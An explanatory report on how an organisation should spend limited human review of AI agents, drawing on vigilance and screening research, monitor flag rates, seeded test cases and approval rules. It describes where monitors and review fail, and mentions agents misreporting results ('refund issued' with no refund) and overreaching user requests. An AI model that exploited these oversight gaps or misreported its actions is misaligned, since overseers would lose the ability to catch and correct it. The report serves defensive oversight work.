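# Where to Spend Limited Human Review of an AI Agent: Launch, Updates, Incidents and Random Checks

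## The review budget and the moments at which it can be spent

Human review of an AI agent means a person examines what the agent has done or proposes to do, and can stop or undo an action, or change the agent's set-up. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists running code, calling outside software and sending messages to other agents as typical actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a tool as a function the agent can call through a structured interface. An online shop's customer-service agent, for example, may have one tool for looking up orders and others for issuing refunds and writing to customers. A language model picks a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it has dealt with the request or given up.

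A session is one such task from start to finish, together with the record of everything the agent did. In a problem session, the agent did something harmful or unauthorised, such as refunding the wrong account. The problem rate is the share of sessions in which this happens. Reviewers need fairly standard information from the record. The reviewers' form in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents on long tasks, has fields for the user's request, the agent's reply, each tool call and its output, and the state of the system before and after. The system state matters because an agent can write "refund issued" when the ledger shows no refund or two refunds.

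Such records are long. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) says they are filled with whole web pages, blocks of raw data, error traces and repeated tool output. Even an AI judge may need a shortened version.

At the largest developers, people read almost none of this material. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the public figures. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automatic monitors (software, usually another AI model, that scores sessions and flags the suspicious ones) flag about 100,000 records a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records in a thousand, people read one in a million or fewer of all records. Hiring more readers would not close this gap. A single OpenAI mathematics run, with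 around 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, produced text that would take one full-time reader about 3,500 to 4,500 years to read.

Most organisations operate at a much smaller scale. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before intervention. But even short sessions can be too numerous to review in full. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 sessions a week. The shop pays for 40 reviewer-hours a week, and reading one session properly takes 12 minutes, so its review budget is 200 sessions a week, or 2%. Suppose also that a reviewer who opens a problem session notices the problem half the time, a detection rate of 0.5.

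If 1% of sessions are problem sessions, the week contains 100 of them. Reviewers who pick their 200 sessions at random will, on average, open two of these and notice the problem in one. The shop therefore cannot use review as ordinary quality control, in which inspectors catch most of the bad items. Azevedo (2026) calculates in *Minimal Oversight* that if an agent gets 55% of its tasks right and reviewers catch 65% of errors, they must check at least 85% of the output to reach a target of 80%. Since the shop can review only 2% of sessions, the value of review has to come from which sessions reviewers choose and what people do with the findings.

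### Before the act or after it

With advance approval, the agent waits for a person to approve an action before taking it, while with later review it acts and a person reads the record afterwards. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) makes much the same distinction between a human who takes part in each decision and one who supervises automated execution and steps in reactively.

Advance approval can prevent harm that later review can't undo, such as sending a private address to a stranger. But the agent has to wait at every pause, and a person has to be available to respond. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that one reason is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude, the company's own model, classed 0.8% of 998,481 sampled calls as irreversible.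 If the shop's agent makes 20 calls a session, requiring approval for 0.8% of them would mean 1,600 approvals a week, which would take 27 of the 40 hours at a minute each. The shop's true share is probably higher, because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

Approvals and later reviews compete for the same people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats approving agent actions as drawing on a finite pool of attention, and simulates a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through; when it sent 64% of actions, 42% did. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the percentages mean little. The result is still a warning that an organisation can become less safe by exceeding its review budget.

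Later review also gives the reviewer more context. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together, because people judge related actions better side by side. A session is a natural unit for this.

### Too few reviews, or reviews too late

Review can fail because a fixed budget covers too few assessments or because the assessments arrive too late to help. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes these as problems of throughput and latency. Adding reviewers increases throughput, but it does little about latency if nobody opens Monday's records until Friday, or if a reviewer who spots trouble has no authority to switch the agent off.

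Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's reading, and from the reading to the remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Starting to read sooner would have saved at most three minutes. In another incident, the long delay came before detection. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, an incident of April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

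When flags arrive faster than staff can read them, reviews are delayed. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 a week. Clearing the backlog would take almost two years, though they note that people would probably work faster in an emergency. The shop, at 200 a week, would need 25 weeks and could read nothing else in that time. Quiet months are poor evidence that capacity is adequate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", the state in which agents outpace their overseers, can set in long before any particular failure slips through.

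### What one review is worth

When a reviewer finds a problem, the shop may be able to stop or repair the harm in that session by reversing a refund or warning the customer. The finding may also expose a defect, meaning a fault in the agent or its set-up that keeps producing problem sessions until someone fixes it. For example, the refund tool might accept any order number without checking whose order it is. If that fault causes ten bad refunds a week and would otherwise have lasted eight more weeks, fixing it prevents 80 problem sessions, which matters far more than correcting the one refund that revealed it.

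The shop loses this larger gain if its reviewers correct errors without recording them. The corrections then hide the agent's errors, an effect Azevedo calls masking. In one of Azevedo's examples, an agent succeeds two times in three and a corrector catches 70% of the errors, so anyone who looks only at the corrected results will think the agent is 35% more competent than it is. Reviewers should log what they find as well as what they fix.

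Both gains fit into one expression:

**value of a review per minute = (p × d × L) ÷ t**

Here p is the chance that the session contains a problem, d is the detection rate, L is the loss the shop averts, now and later, if the reviewer notices the problem, and t is the reading time in minutes. Delay can reduce L, because a refund the shop could reverse on Tuesday may be impossible to reverse by the end of the month.

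The expression comes from the mathematics of search, with L added because some problems do far more harm than others. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a searcher who looks for an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each box has its own probability of holding the object (p), chance that a look will reveal it (d), and search time (t). David Blackwell and, independently, Black in 1965 showed that the searcher minimizes the expected time to find the object by always looking next in the box with the highest p × d ÷ t, revising p after each failed look. The theory fits agent review imperfectly. The searcher's object certainly exists and stays where it is, whereas an agent keeps producing new problems. The theory also treats repeated looks as independent, but a reviewer who missed something once may well miss it again for the same reason.

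A small calculation shows the effect of each term. In the base row, the shop's reviewers open a randomly chosen routine session, and prompt action on an average problem would save $1,000. The other rows change one term at a time.

| Session | p | d | L | Value of the review | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, picked by chance | 1% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $5 | $0.42 |
| Flagged as suspicious | 10% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $50 | $4.17 |
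| Routine, tired reviewer | 1% | 0.25 | $1,000 | $2.50 | $0.21 |
| Routine, but any problem stems from a defect with 20 more problem sessions to come | 1% | 0.5 | $21,000 | $105 | $8.75 |

If the detection rate d starts at 0.5, improving it can at most double the value of a review. Choosing a better session to review can multiply that value by ten or more, and so can catching a defect that would otherwise have lasted a long time. But d multiplies every other factor, and it can fall towards zero. It tends to fall the longer a person watches for rare events (the vigilance decrement) and as the targets become rarer (the prevalence effect). Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to d. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects because they ran generic checks, yet they felt sure of their work. A team that wants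 to know its d has to put known problems (seeded cases) in the queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models whether review is worthwhile at all by comparing the expected harm of an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. If errors do not spread, the best policy is to review everything when the harm is larger than the cost and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, some review is worthwhile even when the harm is smaller. In the model's low-stakes case, where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to check about a fifth of actions. In effect, reviewers in the model catch every error. If they caught only half, the harm would have to be twice the cost for a review to break even. If the shop's reviewers cost $50 an hour, each reading costs $10, and only the chance of a defect could justify opening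 the routine session in the table's top row.

### Where the next minute should go

The shop has already fixed its review budget at 40 hours and now has to divide them. Time spent on one kind of session is unavailable for the others, just as, Azevedo observes, a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for the fragile one. The shop should therefore move time from sessions where another minute of review would prevent less harm to those where it would prevent more, until no further move would help.

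The shop should assign reviewers by the value of the next minute of review, which can be much lower than the average. When d is 0.5, a second, independent reading of the same session is worth about half as much as the first, because it can only find what the first reader missed. The value also falls across sessions. If an update has introduced a defect that spoils one session in ten, and d is still 0.5, the first 50 readings have a 92% chance of revealing it, and the next 50 add only seven percentage points. Once the defect has been found, each further sighting prevents only the harm in its own session. The 100 readings look worthwhile on average, but the shop should have moved the reviewers elsewhere long before the last of them.

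There is a strong case for spending review time at several points in an agent's life. At launch the agent has no track record in its new job, so p is a guess, and any defect in the set-up could persist for the whole deployment, which makes L large. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its reviews almost always happen within a week, and within a few days during early deployments.

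An update is any change to the agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions or kind of work. It can introduce new defects, and it also makes earlier reviews less reliable for estimating p, because they covered the agent as it was before the change.

After an incident, p rises sharply for every session that resembles the one that went wrong, and some of the harm may still be reversible. The demand for review can be enormous. After several security incidents were discovered, Anthropic used software to search roughly 481 million records and passed 9.2 million of them to a second automated stage. Work may also have to wait for reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company kept some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them by hand.

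Routine running takes up most of the year in between, and here the shop has to choose how to pick sessions for review. In risk-ranked review, people start with the sessions most likely to contain serious harm, often using an automatic monitor's scores. In random review, they draw sessions by chance, with a known probability for each. The table makes a flagged session worth ten times a random one, but this supports ranking less strongly than it appears to, because p is itself an estimate and a ranking can only reflect dangers that a person or monitor has learned to recognise. If a defect produces ten problem sessions a week and all of them score low, risk-ranked review may never reach them. If the shop drew all 200 sessions by chance, its reviewers would notice the first problem session after about ten weeks on average; with 40 random draws a week, it would take them about a year.

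## How reliably people notice rare problems

The shop's figures are based on a reviewer noticing the problem in half of the problem sessions they open. The true rate could be much higher or lower, and it may change over an afternoon. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how often people notice rare events. They mostly used radar-like displays, luggage X-rays and mammograms, but their results are a fair guide to what raises and lowers a reviewer's detection rate.

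### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They missed more signals as a flight went on, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, as the National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts.

Mackworth's test, published in 1948, was deliberately dull. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face one step a second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Volunteers had to report the skips. About one movement in a hundred was therefore a skip, which matches the shop's assumed problem rate.

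Some volunteers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a fall of about 10% in the first half hour and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The rest break fully restored performance. A telephone message urging the volunteer to try harder also restored it for a while, but a warning to be especially alert at a certain point had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the telephone message as an interruption, like the break. They add that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline.

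Many later experiments found a similar vigilance decrement. In a 1974 review cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. This pattern is an average, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow it closely. A manager therefore can't assume that a particular reviewer's attention will drop at minute 30.

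A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies. On average, people were worse at telling signals from other events in the last part of a watch than in the first. Klein and Feltmate report this drop as 0.71 when divided by a measure of the statistical noise in each study. That is a sizeable effect by the usual standards of psychology, but it doesn't convert directly into a share of missed signals.

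### Failing to see a problem, or declining to report it

A reviewer who catches fewer problems late in the day may have become worse at telling bad sessions from good ones, or may be as good at this as before but want more evidence before raising an alarm. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone can't distinguish these two causes. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each.

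Signal detection theory assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Items with a signal give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for items with and without a signal overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. It is different from the detection rate d. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer raises an alarm.

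Suppose the evidence averages 0 in sound sessions and 2 in problem sessions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and a fresh reviewer raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1.5.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold | Problem sessions caught | Sound sessions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% |
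| Later, with lower sensitivity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 6.7% |

The detection rate falls to 50% in both cases, but if the shop's reviewers read 198 sound sessions in a week, they would wrongly flag about 5 with a stricter threshold and about 13 with lower sensitivity. A reviewer with a stricter threshold can get back to 69% detection by relaxing it. A reviewer with lower sensitivity would have to drop the threshold to 1.0 to catch 69%, and would then wrongly flag 16% of sound sessions, or about 31 a week.

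Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter threshold and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate quote a 1970s review by Swets, who concluded that thresholds consistently became stricter with time. Sensitivity fell less often, and by about 20% when it did. In the same decade, Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. The 1995 meta-analysis found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

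Thomson and colleagues have since challenged that finding. Observers in these experiments often raise almost no false alarms, so a stricter threshold can lower only the hits, and the standard calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures and added lures, such as the names of other animals. When they analyzed only the responses to targets and lures, the threshold still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that false-alarm rates near zero can mislead, but they think it goes too far to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every kind of watching task.

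The evidence gives the shop more reason to worry about stricter thresholds, which are also easier to correct. Some early experimenters asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer. Reviewers could do this on a four-point scale, and a colleague could recheck sessions marked "probably fine". If false alarms fell, the shop could then check whether reviewers had started letting doubtful cases go.

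### Why attention fails

According to one family of theories, watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than it can recover. According to another, the task offers too little to do, so people get bored and their minds wander. In a third, the resource-control account, the total resource stays constant, but people gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to daydreaming.

A harder task should steepen the decline if people's mental resources are running out, but reduce it if they are bored. Hemmerich and colleagues find support for both predictions. Greater demands and lack of sleep have worsened the decline in some experiments, while more varied and engaging tasks have improved performance in others, and people report more off-task thoughts as time passes. One study found a marked decline under low and high mental load but not under moderate load. Later studies have not always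 reproduced this result, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all cases.

Part of the decline may come from lapses, when the person isn't attending to the task at all. Experimenters can look for lapses by varying the strength of the signal, because a person with reduced sensitivity should still notice a very strong signal but will miss it during a lapse. One experiment that used this method found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses. When other researchers applied it to a large existing dataset, evidence for lapses replaced the earlier evidence for lower sensitivity.

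The same reasoning can help the shop work out why its reviewers miss problems. If they miss a blatant one, such as a refund sent twice to the same account, they probably need a break or a different task. If they miss only subtle ones, training is more likely to help.

### The rarer the problem, the more people miss

Even a rested reviewer is more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched artificial baggage X-rays. Their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most one display in ten contains a target.

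Experienced professionals also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

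The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. But knowing that no patient was at risk would, if anything, have made them less careful. Chen and Howe also cite evidence of the prevalence effect in transportation security officers.

When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, and they often stop searching sooner. This is sensible in everyday life, because most apparent sightings of something very rare are mistakes. These habits are hard to change through training or design. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list failed attempts, including forcing people to wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

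For the shop, this means that p and d in the value-of-review formula are linked. If one flagged session in ten contains a problem, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the problems there than in a pile where only one session in a hundred does. If the shop reads 160 flagged sessions and 40 random ones, it can mix them in one unlabelled queue with an overall problem rate of about 8%, so that reviewers don't read the random sessions expecting to find nothing.

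### How far reading a record resembles watching a clock

Mackworth's signal appeared only briefly, so a volunteer who looked away missed it, but a reviewer can scroll back through an agent's record. Reviewing the record is more like reading mammograms than watching radar, because mammogram readers also decide when to move on.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. About 1% of the women had a cancer that was found at screening or within the next three years. The share of cancers that the experts caught did not fall measurably over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which for most of them meant more than two hours of reading. Over that stretch, their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they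 recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. They seem to have applied a stricter threshold for recall, which mostly removed false alarms. The experts chose their own breaks, so the study doesn't show that a supervisor could impose the same hours without harm.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that correct detections fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, and stop when they liked, caught as many fake threats as those who worked the usual 20 minutes. Detection declined when the bags came quickly.

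Reading agent records at five an hour should therefore cause less decline than the clock did. Turan's simulated reviewer, who tires after 25 requests, is more like Mackworth's volunteers than like these radiologists. But the radiologists in Evans's clinic also worked at their own speed and still showed the prevalence effect, so self-pacing does not remove it. Agent records also take 12 minutes each to read, compared with about a minute for a mammogram. Specialists have studied the forms of breast cancer for decades, while a harmful refund may look normal until the reviewer checks who placed the order.

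Watching an agent live is more like the Mackworth clock test, in which people watch a moving pointer for rare double jumps, than later review is. This is particularly so if actions scroll past and the reviewer must stop a bad one within seconds. A study in which 1,053 testers approved agent commands covers approval before the commands run, not later review.

### Shifts, breaks and pace

Existing rules for similar work are stricter than the mammography results justify. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a limit of 20 to 30 minutes' continuous viewing in European baggage screening and breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in English cervical screening. They recommend letting mammogram readers choose their own breaks.

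The shop could split its 40 hours among four people, each reading about ten sessions over two hours a day and spending the rest of the day on other work. They could take breaks whenever they liked, preferably between sessions. Two hours is within the range that most of the English experts managed without missing more cancers, but it is not a tested limit for agent records. For live monitoring, changing the person watching every 20 to 30 minutes would be safer.

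A short break may not fully restore people's ability to notice problems. Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully, but in the 40-minute task in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, sensitivity after a break was still lower than in the first ten minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends both breaks and rotation, in which people move between tasks or between versions of a task with and without AI help.

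Regular feedback also helps. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which the standardised drop in sensitivity was 0.40 among people who received regular feedback and 1.09 among those who did not. With real sessions, the shop often can't give such feedback because it doesn't know which ones contain problems.

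Five sessions an hour should be a planning average, not a quota. A reviewer with a quota who gets a very long record has to skim either that record or the next one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* advises organisations to drop targets that reward volume and to watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. That pattern is worth following up, but faster reading alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since the mammogram readers sped up by a quarter without missing more cancers.

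### Seeded cases

Airports directly measure how well screeners detect threats. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require in baggage screening. It inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots the picture learns at once that the threat was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

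To make its own seeded cases, the shop could copy the record of a session the agent handled correctly and alter it so that, for example, a refund goes to another customer's account. The altered record must be consistent throughout, or reviewers will learn to spot the editing. The shop must also keep it out of its real books. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and told the radiologist about the test only when he or she tried to file an abnormal report.

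A small number of seeds gives only a very rough estimate of the detection rate. The table shows the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result (a 95% Wilson interval) when reviewers catch exactly half of the seeds.

| Seeds caught | Plausible detection rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% | 4 hours |
| 25 of 50 | 37% to 63% | 10 hours |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 20 hours |
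| 200 of 400 | 45% to 55% | 80 hours |

After 20 seeds, the shop would not know whether its reviewers miss three problems in ten or seven. Planting five seeds a week would take one hour of the budget and give the shop 20 seeds after four weeks and 100 after 20 weeks. Detecting a change would take longer, because the shop needs about 93 seeds before a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, and 93 after it, to have an 80% chance of noticing. It should therefore pool results across reviewers at first and be slow to judge an individual on a bad month.

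Seeding also raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because reviewers catch a larger share of problems when problems are more common. Five seeds in a queue of 200 raise the share of sessions with a problem from 1% to about 3.5%. If the shop seeds for a month and then stops, the measured rate will probably overstate the share of problems reviewers catch in the months that follow. Seeding a few cases all the time is better.

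The extra detection is useful, but it may not extend to every kind of problem. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 160 people searched for two rare targets, the letters T and O, among similar shapes. Extra trials with a known target and feedback made people better at finding the letter that appeared in them. When only one letter appeared in these trials, people became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently seeded letter. If all the shop's seeds are misdirected refunds, its reviewers may get better at finding only those. The seeds should also cover leaked addresses, unauthorised account changes and whatever else the shop fears. Even then, the shop can't use them to measure how well reviewers detect problems nobody has thought of.

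### Two readers

In English breast screening, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms separately, and a third reader or a group usually settles disagreements, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. If two reviewers each catch half the problems, and their misses are independent, together they catch 75% but need twice the total reading time.

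Two reviewers may well tend to miss the same problems. Chen and Howe cite an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which one searcher tended to miss what the other had missed, although Becker and colleagues describe the wider evidence on double reading as mixed. A partial explanation from *Errors in visual search* is that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but are more likely to miss the same faint targets each time. So a second reviewer protects well against momentary inattention, but much less well against harm that neither person knows how to recognise. Pairing a payments specialist with a privacy specialist would probably help more than pairing two people with the same training.

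Chen and Howe also tested whether one reader plus many seeded cases could outperform two readers for the same total work. Adding the seeded cases raised the share of searches with a target to 44%. Observers became more willing to report a target, but the experiments gave no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

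Double reading has another use, which is to estimate how many problems both readers missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 problem sessions in a batch and reviewer B, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. B's ten findings serve as a test of A, who caught six of them, or 60%. If A's 12 findings are 60% of the total, the batch holds about 20 problem sessions. Between them the reviewers found 16, so about 4 escaped both. The general formula is:

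**missed by both ≈ (found only by A × found only by B) ÷ found by both**

Here that is 6 × 4 ÷ 6 = 4. The estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss problems independently, and it will usually be too low if some problems are harder to see than others. If the batch also held ten subtle problems that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would be the same and the formula would still give 4, but the true number would be 14. The method also fails if B can see A's verdict. Most centres in the English mammography study let the second expert see the first one's decision, so this calculation can't be used there.

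Having enough sessions read twice takes a lot of reviewer time. If one flagged session in ten contains a problem, the shop needs 200 flagged sessions to get about 20 problems, and the second reading alone takes 40 hours, a full week's review budget. Reviewing 20 seeds takes four hours. Occasional double reading is still worthwhile because it tests reviewers on real problems rather than on seeds their colleagues invented.

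### Loss of skill among overseers

Reviewers can also get worse over years. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies her argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A shop employee who settled refund disputes every day knows what a proper settlement looks like, but after two years of only reading the agent's settlements, they may start to treat the agent's habits as the standard.

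The paper cites experienced software developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also warns that developers may train agents on the approvals of tired overseers, which would reward output that is easy to approve without careful checking. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports and from people using AI in their own work. It remains uncertain how quickly dedicated reviewers lose skill. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the paper argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to follow across many steps.

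The paper's proposed remedy is for people to regularly do the underlying work without AI. The shop could set aside a random sample of refund disputes for its reviewers to decide from scratch, so that they see ordinary cases as well as the odd ones the agent can't handle. If each of the four reviewers spent an hour a week on this, it would take four hours in total, enough time to read 20 sessions. A less time-consuming option is for reviewers to read the customer's request and write down what they would do before they look at what the agent did. That gives them some practice and makes them less likely to adopt the agent's answer.

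The shop could test whether the practice works by giving it to two of the four reviewers and comparing how many seeded cases each pair catches. At five seeds a week, the test would need about nine months to have a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 50%.

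## Deciding which actions need approval in advance

Advance approval delays the agent and takes time away from later review. The shop can decide when it is worthwhile by reusing the expression p × d × L, where p is now the chance that the requested action is wrong. L should count only the harm that later review could not undo.

Customers sometimes ask for a refund to a different card from the one they paid with. If one in 200 of these requests is a fraud or a mistake, and each of those loses the shop $800 for good, an approver who stops half of them saves an average of $2 per request. A minute of the approver's time costs 83 cents at $50 an hour, so approval is worth the money. Refunds to the original card mostly don't justify the cost of advance approval, because the shop can reverse them for several days and a reviewer who reads the session within that time can still get the money back.

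### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* in 2025. The report names three factors that make close control more necessary: the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do. High-stakes agents include those that handle personal or financial data, can create legal liability or can alter critical systems. The report is mainly about software that watches agents and halts them or calls a person, but the same factors help decide which actions need approval in advance.

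An agent's broad powers matter because one error can lead to many. To decide which actions need approval, the shop can estimate how many customers an error would reach before someone could stop it. The agent handles about 60 sessions an hour, so a wrong change to the refund rules at 5 p.m. could affect some 950 sessions by 9 the next morning.

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which actions need approval. The Partnership's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deletions and sent messages, which make up most of what a customer-service agent does apart from looking things up.

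The shop first lists every action the agent's tools allow, with separate entries where the amount or the recipient changes the risk. For each entry, it writes down the worst plausible loss, how long it could still undo the action, and how far the harm would spread before staff reacted. Then it looks for ways to reduce the risk without requiring approval. For example, it can make deletion reversible for 30 days by keeping deleted accounts that long, and it can remove any tools the agent doesn't need. A person approves only the actions that could still do serious harm that nobody could repair in time.

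| Action | Worst plausible loss | Can the shop undo it? | Reach before staff react | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Little, unless the agent passes the data on | Not needed | None | Allow |
| Email the customer who wrote in | Usually small | No | One customer | Automatic check |
| Refund the card that paid | Price of the order | For several days | One customer | Automatic check |
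| Delete an account | Order history | Yes, with a 30-day copy | One customer | Allow |
| Refund a different card | Price of the order | No | One customer | Person approves |
| Email 5,000 customers | A leak or false promise to all of them | No | 5,000 customers | Person approves |
| Change the refund rules | Errors in every later refund | Only in part | 60 sessions an hour | Remove the tool |

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that such limits don't make monitoring unnecessary, because limits work only against failures someone has predicted. They also report that the share of tools used for actions such as editing files or moving money rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The shop should redo its list whenever the agent gets a new tool.

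Thresholds for approval should be written down, because judgments of risk vary. Turan had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions in the roles of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

Marking an action "ask a person" only postpones the decision, and whoever writes the list will be tempted to do it for everything doubtful. It makes sense where the approver will know something the rule's author could not, such as whether a particular customer really has a new card. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport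 lounge pass. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who set no rules and decided each action as it came. Yan added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, and the study can't show why that group was more lenient.

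The number of approval requests depends on the agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where people can often undo a change. Claude also judged the calls one at a time and couldn't always tell a real transaction from a simulated one. The low figure supports requiring approval for only a small minority of actions, but the shop has to count how many of its own agent's actions are irreversible.

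### How well people judge approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default on its individual and team plans. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sorting actions much as the shop does. Tools that only read or search run unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Other actions, including most shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a separate language model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower pass rechecks them. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,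 a person takes over.

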